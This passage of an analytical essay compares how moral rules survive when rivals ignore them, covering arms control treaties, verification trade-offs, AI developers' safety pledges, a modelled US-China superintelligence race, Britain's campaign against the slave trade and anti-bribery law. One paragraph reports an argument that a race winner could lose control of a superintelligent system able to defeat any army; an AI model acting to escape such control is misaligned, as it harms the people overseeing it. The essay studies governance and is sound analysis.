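| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | Inspections of civilian nuclear material | North Korea left in 2003 | UN sanctions from 2006 |
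| Biological Weapons Convention | since 1975 | No inspectorate | Secret Soviet programme | No penalty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | since 1997 | Permanent inspectorate | Syria used sarin and chlorine | Missile strikes by three members, loss of voting rights |
| Mine Ban Treaty | since 1999 | Members' own reports | Five members left in 2025 and 2026 | A statement of regret |
| New START | 2011 to 2026 | Satellites and inspections | Russia suspended it in 2023 | The United States stopped sharing data |

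### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they own. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the destruction and also visit civilian chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that eight countries had declared. It finished eleven years after the final deadline and faced no penalty.

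Declared stockpiles of chemical weapons are easy to check, since an inspector can watch the shells go into the furnace, but hidden ones are harder to check. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent on a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

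In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia pressed its Syrian ally to give way, and within weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which had left the country by June 2014. But in April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint inquiry by the UN and the treaty's inspectorate blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, at other sites in 2018. The treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

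The inspectors in Syria did their job reasonably well. The trouble came afterwards, because a violator with a powerful ally can block a joint response, leaving only what a few members are willing to do on their own.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks by 1973. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect. They learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the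 Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

For nearly twenty years, the United States obeyed the ban on biological weapons while the Soviet Union violated it. This seems to have put the United States at only a small disadvantage, mainly because it still had nuclear weapons and its planners thought biological weapons had little military use. A constrained agent with no substitute for what it gives up would be at a greater disadvantage.

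Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would expose biodefence and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons for the time being, but they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. The strongest enforcers of the ban are therefore exempt from it, and the members without weapons have complained about this for decades. A coalition whose members all follow the constraints they enforce would at least avoid that complaint.

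North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from its Yongbyon site and found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, so detection worked. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. Twenty years of UN sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm. The deterrence condition failed, presumably because the government expects the bomb to keep it in power and values that more than the trade it has lost.

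Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty and American alliances may both deserve some of the credit. The alliances gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

### Signatories that were willing anyway

Most members of arms control treaties seem to comply, but it's hard to tell how much of that compliance the treaties caused. Suppose 90 out of 100 states don't want a weapon and the other ten do. All 90 sign a ban, along with five of the ten, and two of those five cheat. Compliance is 93 out of 95, or 98 per cent, yet the ban has changed the behaviour of three states at most. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, makes a similar argument, pointing out that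 states often comply with treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

Undetected cheating distorts the figures further. In 1985, a count of proven violations would have made the Biological Weapons Convention look like a success, even though the Soviet Union was secretly running a large biological weapons program.

The informative cases are states that wanted a weapon, signed a treaty forbidding it, and then faced some attempt at enforcement. The Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria, Libya and North Korea are nearly the only ones. These are too few to estimate how often enforcement works, especially since the weapon, the enforcer and the danger to the government differed from case to case.

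### Inspections that would help an attacker

Arms treaties of any kind are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling, because rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome their weapons would have secured and save the money they spend on them. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of global output.

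Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole story, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. They show that if inspection were harmless, some agreement would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its side of the bargain.

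A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 4 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding within the year. Success is worth 100. If the rival finds out, through inspections or because the programme succeeds, the state loses 40 in rewards for compliance. Ignoring that loss, a year of cheating has an expected gain of 16. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspections catch at least 25 per cent of unfinished programmes. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, the expected gain rises to 36, and inspections have to catch about 83 per cent.

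Suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than half of unfinished programmes also reveal so much to the rival that it would do better to attack. Any detection rate between 25 and 50 per cent then supports an agreement in the first case, but no rate does in the second.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without the help of inspectors. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly between civilian and military use, so limits on them would have required inspections, which Britain resisted. British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and officials feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the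 "bareness of the cupboard".

Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missile silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was harder to verify because it covered small missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one production site, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

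Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it was protecting Saddam Hussein's life rather than hiding weapons. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

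The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over the past two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Memoranda and recordings are good evidence that officials worried about what inspections would reveal, but weaker evidence that they would have reached agreements without that worry. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided without the trade-off, which seems too confident, since some people in Washington wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

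In their model, the underlying problem is that the monitoring state can't commit itself not to exploit what it learns. A side constraint against unprovoked attack is such a commitment, so a constrained agent might get access that an ordinary rival would not, provided the inspected state believed in the constraint. The constraint would also have to cover milder kinds of exploitation, such as helping a dictator's domestic opponents. This is not an attack in the usual sense, and many people with strong scruples about starting wars would approve of it.

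Coe and Vaynman mention other ways to soften the trade-off. Better sensors let states check more from a distance. A trusted third party could also inspect and report only whether the state was complying, although the inspectors in Iraq were supposed to play that role.

### Five countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which a victim sets off by stepping on or touching them. Members gave them up largely because mines harm civilians, including long after a war. Russia never joined, and ASIL notes that several other major military powers, including the United States, China, India and Israel, didn't either. Members bordering Russia were therefore keeping a moral rule that their most dangerous competitor did not follow.

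On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cited growing threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*) and argued that their countries had to consider every measure that could strengthen deterrence and defence (Baltic Sentinel, *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*). Finland announced the same decision on 1 April. The main reason in all five countries was the Russian military threat, according to Swissinfo.

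The parliaments agreed over the next few months. The three Baltic states deposited their withdrawals at the UN on 27 June (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025), and Finland and Poland had followed by 20 August. Each state then had to wait six months for its withdrawal to take effect.

| Country | Joined | End of notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
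| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

The exit dates come from the demining charity MAG. When the Baltic exits took effect, the Lithuanian defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, again said the reason was the need to strengthen deterrence and defence (Xinhua, *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty*, 2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

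Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave because it was already at war, but the treaty allows only countries that are not in an armed conflict to withdraw. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy nevertheless announced on 29 June 2025 that Ukraine would withdraw. His reason, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), was that Russia had never been a party and used mines "with extreme cynicism". In July Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty instead, and in December they replied that the treaty didn't permit that either. The ban on withdrawing during a conflict gives countries that fear an attack a reason to leave while they are still at peace.

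The episode is mixed evidence on whether a rule can last when only some competitors keep it. All five countries joined knowing that Russia was outside, and kept the ban for between 13 and 22 years, so Russia's refusal to join was not enough to drive them out. They left after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led them to think a Russian attack was more likely. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The treaty still has about 160 members, but most of them face no comparable threat, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would behave if they did.

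The five governments weighed the ban against the danger of invasion rather than treating it as a side constraint, and they changed their minds when the danger grew. When a rule becomes hard for some members to follow, the ones that stay are presumably those that treat it as absolute, as Norway's campaigners do, or those that still find it easy to follow.

It's also unclear how much the ban handicapped its members. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that governments left mainly to show their resolve, and that mines may harm their own citizens more than an invader. Civilians made up 85 per cent of recorded mine casualties in 2023. Some delegations at the members' meeting that December denied that mines had any military value worth claiming. If they are right, the five countries left because of a handicap they only believed they had, and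 a mistaken belief like this can make countries leave a treaty just as a real handicap can.

At that meeting the remaining members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought even that wording too weak. Nobody imposed a penalty, and the treaty had never put any pressure on Russia. The episode shows what can happen to a moral rule when the states that adopted it don't enforce it on outsiders, but not whether enforcement would have helped.

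The United States was for a time a more encouraging case. Though not a member of the treaty, it used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. A rule can evidently influence an outsider without sanctions. But on 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use the mines anywhere in the world.

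### New START and its missing successor

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and each side relied on its own intelligence instead.

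New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, but received no answer.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and sets no limits on weapons. JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue 'peace declaration' at historic summit* notes that it also sets up no framework for negotiations. As of early December 2026, for the first time in decades, no treaty limits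 American or Russian strategic weapons.

Disagreement over terms is currently a bigger obstacle than verification. The American government wants China in any new treaty. China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first, and Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for theirs. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. This looks like the first phase of Fearon's model, in which each party holds out for the terms it likes best. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical work on verification can't achieve much until both sides are open to a deal.

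Some sceptics think arms control itself is a mistake. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that, to protect the arms control process, the United States avoids confronting violators and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty supports the second claim better than the first. The Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missile, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 between them. But the United States took five years to leave the treaty after publicly accusing Russia of a violation in 2014, and such a delay would benefit a violator that gains a little each year.

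Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* suggests that timing also matters. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. If so, a coalition might achieve more by preparing terms and waiting for such a change than by negotiating steadily with a rival whose politics are stable.

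### Pledges among AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI have begun to argue about restraint in similar terms. The developer Anthropic manages the risks of increasingly capable models under its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Like the Baltic governments, it loosened a rule that its rivals did not share. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

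In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic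 and foreign competition, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Amodei had published a second essay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research runs continued, and that Amodei now wanted binding federal law.

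| Measure | Whose conduct it covers | Legal penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 | Anthropic | None named; the company can rewrite it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody (it is a request) | None |
| Pledge on outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None |
| White House accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | None |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | None |

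None of these binds a rival. The accord comes closest, since it sets deadlines for several direct competitors, but a signatory that missed them would risk only embarrassment and the government's displeasure. The federal law Amodei wants would bind his American competitors whether they agreed or not, but not Chinese developers, none of which signed the accord.

The outside evaluators are the item most relevant to Coe and Vaynman's argument. A company will not let a competitor's engineers inspect its training methods, for much the same reason that Britain wouldn't let France count its ammunition. An independent evaluator could report whether the company was keeping its promises without revealing those methods. This depends on everyone trusting the evaluator not to leak secrets.

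### Could states verify an agreement on AI?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think states could, at least for the most dangerous systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour racing assume the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, the losing side has reason to attack before the race ends, and the winner might lose control of a system able to defeat any army. They add that even a system under control would concentrate enough power to threaten the winner's democracy.

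They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to racing and races only because it expects the other to. Suppose joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 6, racing together 3, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to do the same. Verification can supply that confidence. If racing alone were worth 12 instead, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do, so reassurance wouldn't help.

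The proposal depends on what the rival wants. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly seek survival, because advocates of racing assume it too. That makes it a fair reply to those advocates, but it leaves out rivals that want dominance, let alone those that want as much power as possible.

They also assume that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that this is true of AI in general. In *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), they had already asked how states can limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical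 and run through the whole economy. Inspectors would therefore need access to a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones, which is the most severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

The two positions partly address different cases, since a vast training run may be easier to detect than an ordinary model in a missile. But Katzke and Futerman wrote about a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project. In 2026 the developers who believe they are close to automating AI research are companies that sell the same line of models to the public, which makes it harder to imagine separating the two cases cleanly.

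Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies in place of a universal treaty. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to win government contracts and to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets, a pressure similar to that of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. This pressure would be weakest on a developer that has its own chips and sells only to a government.

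## Powerful states that imposed a moral rule on rivals: the slave trade and foreign bribery

Arms control treaties bind only the states that sign them, but a state much stronger than its competitors can give up a practice itself and then pay, pressure or force the others to do the same. Britain did this with the Atlantic slave trade in the nineteenth century, and the United States has tried to do it with the bribery of foreign officials since 1977.

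### Britain leaves the slave trade and its rivals carry on

The British slave trade was the largest in the world when Parliament banned it in 1807. According to the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), British ships carried 52 per cent of the people transported as slaves between 1791 and 1805. British colonies, which depended on slave labour, grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar.

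Abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain's example, but few did. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar had fallen to 15 per cent. Some British subjects kept trading slaves under foreign flags.

British governments began by asking, and sometimes paying, other governments to end the slave trade. Britain paid Portugal £300,000 in 1815 and Spain £400,000 in 1817. By 1826 France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to end the trade, but a warship had no right to stop another country's merchant ships in peacetime. Britain therefore wanted treaties that also let each navy search ships flying the other's flag, set up mixed courts with officials from both countries to try captured ships, and allowed those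 courts to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if it had no captives on board.

Some of the terms protected the other side from abuse. One treaty in the collection *Legislation on the slave trade* normally allowed only officers of at least lieutenant's rank to search ships. Britain also paid its crews. An 1821 law listed in *Acts of Parliament on slavery and the slave trade* granted bounties for captives found on Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch ships, much as Castellón's irrigators gave accusers a third of each fine. A bounty paid per captive gives a crew a reason to wait until a slaver has loaded before seizing it.

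The larger problem was that slavers could avoid being searched if even one country's ships were off limits to the Royal Navy. When Britain signed a treaty with one country, captains switched to the flag of another, often the United States, so even a nearly complete set of treaties stopped very little of the trade.

The mixed courts at Sierra Leone had tried 528 ships by the end of 1845 and condemned 501 of them, according to the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1845*. They had freed 64,625 people since 1819. Many captives died before they could be freed. On four ships in the Brazilian trade that went before a separate British court there, 2,032 of 2,829 survived. By the usual estimate, the whole naval campaign captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. At that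 rate, the Sierra Leone courts freed roughly one person for every twenty transported from 1819 to 1845.

### Force against Portugal and Brazil

Britain became more aggressive after 1835. It increased its ships off West Africa from fewer than ten to about thirty by the mid-1840s. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain.

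Brazil's agreement to mutual search and mixed courts expired in 1845. In the Commons debate that July, recorded in Hansard, one speaker pointed out that Brazil was now no more bound by those provisions than Britain was. Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act anyway. It let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and let British courts judge them without Brazilian officials. Under the text in *Legislation on the slave trade*, these courts were to treat the ships as if they were British-owned slavers, and the officers who seized them were protected from being sued. Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, took more care than his predecessor Lord Palmerston over what *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) calls "the façade of legality".

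Britain seized slave ships at sea for five years without stopping the trade to Brazil. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and attacked slave depots on shore. By September the Brazilian government had agreed to enforce its own ban on importing slaves.

Britain was much more careful with countries that could fight back. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. France cancelled its search agreement in 1845 because its public resented British seizures, and Britain had to accept the cancellation. In 1858 the British navy began pursuing slavers in Cuban waters, but withdrew when the American reaction raised fears that the United States might seize the island. The United States agreed to mutual search only in 1862, during its civil war. Cuba banned further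 slave imports in 1867.

### What the campaign cost

About 5,000 British people died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate the economic loss at 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Loss to Britain | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
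| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent. The published total matches the sum without exports to West Africa, which may have been left out because they overlap with supplies to slave traders. The larger figures depend on how much slave and sugar business Britain would otherwise have kept, so they are less certain than the naval budget.

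Even with a wide margin of error, nearly all of Britain's loss came from its own withdrawal from slavery, and only a tiny part came from enforcement. For a dominant enforcer, policing a rule may be much cheaper than following it. But the 0.05 per cent spent on enforcement achieved little for forty years, and it was enough in the end partly because Britain already had the world's strongest navy for other reasons.

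The damage was also closer to a one-off loss than to slower growth. After six decades, the economy was about 1.8 per cent smaller than it might have been. If it had grown 1.8 percentage points more slowly each year, it would have been about two thirds smaller. Sugar growers fell further and further behind their rivals, but British West Indian sugar had been worth only about 4 per cent of national income, and the rest of the economy kept growing. A constraint that slowed a country's main source of growth would be far harder to maintain for sixty years.

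British consumers' demand for sugar also undermined their navy's efforts to suppress the slave trade. For years Britain had taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its colonies. When it ended the extra tax in 1846, sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose, and so did their demand for slaves. By the late 1840s slave traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the peak of the 1780s.

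### Moral politics or commercial interest

French and American critics at the time suspected that Britain wanted an excuse to control the seas. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard that argument as discredited because the slave trade and sugar production were near record levels when Parliament acted.

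The commercial argument is stronger for the later campaign against foreign slavers. British planters could no longer import slaves, so they stood to gain if their competitors couldn't either, and they did support tough enforcement. But by the late 1830s planters had almost no influence in Parliament, and cutting off slaves to Cuba and Brazil would have made sugar more expensive for everyone else in Britain.

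Some Brazilian histories treat the Aberdeen Act as retaliation for Brazil's 1844 increase in import duties. The timing fits, but the search agreement expired in the same period, and Britain had already treated Portugal in much the same way.

Kaufmann and Pape think the explanation lies in British domestic politics. The most committed abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. They believed that slavery, the aristocracy and the established church were all parts of a corrupt order that would bring divine punishment on the country. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, and the gap between the two main parties was usually 4 to 16 per cent of the vote, so neither party could safely ignore them. In 1841 a Whig government fell because 33 of its own MPs deserted it over its proposal to let in slave-grown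 sugar on equal terms.

Votes in Parliament support the same conclusion. Members voted on several attempts to withdraw the expensive African patrols. A study of those votes by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor in support for keeping the patrols.

Kaufmann and Pape conclude that people who think their own society is already good have a reason to save its strength, both to protect what it has achieved and to do more good later. Reformers who think their society is corrupt have less to protect, so they will accept larger losses. A coalition of constrained agents that cared about the very long run could easily use the same reasoning to justify postponing enforcement. That would be a mistake if its rivals were growing faster, because each decade of delay would make its share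 harder to hold.

Acting alone may even have helped Britain. In a joint effort, each government asks whether it is doing more than its share. Britain had no other government to leave the work to, and its politicians came to treat success as a matter of national prestige.

### Whether the navy ended the trade

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. Brazil is the best evidence for this view. It ignored its own promises to end the trade for more than twenty years, then gave way within three months of the British attacks on its harbours.

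Brazil's foreign minister, Paulino José Soares de Souza, maintained in diplomatic correspondence that the cabinet had already committed itself to ending the trade. He had strong reasons to say so, because he needed the support of slave-owning landowners and did not want to appear to have given in to British naval force. Still, British ships could not have policed the whole Brazilian coast for decades. The ban held because Brazilian officials enforced it, which required a government strong enough to override the slave traders.

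Force seems to have mattered less in Cuba, the last big market for the slave trade. Britain had pressed Spain for half a century, but the market closed only after the United States had let the British navy search American ships and had abolished slavery at home. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the British campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly and think harder about alternatives, though these are unlikely to be easy either.

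### The United States bans foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), the first law of its kind, made it a crime for American companies and citizens to bribe foreign officials, even if the bribery took place entirely abroad. It did not bind their foreign competitors. American companies complained that these competitors were still bribing, in some cases more than before, and were taking their business.

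The United States tried to remove that disadvantage by pressing other rich countries to adopt the law, rather than by repealing it. In 1997 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and a few other states agreed on the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each country to make it a crime for its own firms to bribe foreign officials. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, describe the American companies' complaints as critical to this campaign.

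The convention started with much better coverage than Britain's early treaties. Its original signatories accounted for 63.9 per cent of world exports and 85.1 per cent of foreign direct investment (Jensen and Malesky 2017, *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*). It now has 46 parties, but China and India have not joined.

Each government has to prosecute its own exporters. This invites second-order free riding, because a country gains when others stop their firms from bribing but loses business when it stops its own. The main pressure on a lax government comes from peer review, in which officials from other member countries visit, examine its record and publish what they find. These reviews became more demanding from 2010. Basarik Kasap, in *Economic Analysis of OECD Anti-bribery Convention*, stresses that ratifying the convention is very different from enforcing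 it, and that members' enforcement efforts remain contested.

The United States partly made up for this by prosecuting foreign companies, which it can do if, for example, their shares are listed in New York. The Department of Justice says its biggest foreign bribery cases have overwhelmingly been against foreign companies.

### Less bribery, or different bribers

It's hard to tell whether a law has reduced bribery, because the law also makes firms less willing to admit to paying bribes. Jensen and Malesky got around this by using a list experiment in annual surveys of foreign firms in Vietnam from 2010 to 2016. They showed each firm a list of activities and asked only how many it had engaged in. Some firms saw a list that included paying a bribe, and others saw the same list without it. For example, if the average answer were 2.0 on the shorter list and 2.25 on the longer one, about a quarter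 of firms would have paid bribes, though nobody could tell which ones.

About 25 per cent of the firms had paid bribes when registering their business. Before the tougher reviews, firms from member countries, mainly Japanese and South Korean, bribed slightly more than firms from non-members, mainly Taiwanese and Singaporean. Afterwards, bribery at registration fell by nearly 20 percentage points among members' firms. The fall came from firms whose home countries were among the few that actively prosecuted, while firms from members with weak enforcement bribed about as much as before. Results for government contracts were unclear.

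Bribery by firms from non-member countries rose over the same years. According to a summary by the Duke Center for International Development, *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, the rise was large enough to cancel out the fall. *"Leakage" in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of how banning bribery by some firms could cause others to bribe more.

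Suppose a contract is worth $10 million, and a firm outside the convention estimates that bribing would cost it $3 million, including the risk. If four equally placed rivals are also bribing, a bribe gives the firm a one in five chance of winning, worth $2 million, so it stays honest. If the convention makes three of them stop, the firm's chance rises to one in two, worth $5 million, and it pays the bribe.

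Corruption among foreign investors in Vietnam may have been rising anyway, so evidence from Vietnam alone can't show whether this is what happened. Crippa and colleagues collected more than a thousand alleged cases of cross-border bribery worldwide between 2000 and 2019. They counted only cases that someone outside the briber's home country had discovered, so that having keen prosecutors wouldn't make a country look more corrupt.

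Where firms subject to the tougher enforcement faced little competition from other firms, their recorded bribery fell by about its previous average, to nearly zero. Where competition was fiercest, recorded cases among other firms rose by nearly twice as much as those among the regulated firms fell. This fits the model well, but the data include only bribes that were discovered, so the same pattern could appear if investigators had become more interested in firms from outside the convention.

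This may be the most worrying result in either case for an enforcement coalition. Because the convention restrained the firms it bound, it made bribery more profitable for the rest. Total bribery could therefore rise even while every member complied.

The handicap depended, however, on how corrupt the host country was. In a study of investments by 3,871 firms between 2006 and 2011, Crippa found that firms under anti-bribery laws were 27 per cent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries and 52 per cent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. Perhaps a firm can refuse a less determined official more easily if it can truthfully say that its own government would prosecute it. Where every official demands a bribe, a firm that refuses to pay has to stay out of the country.

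### The enforcer counts the rule as a handicap again

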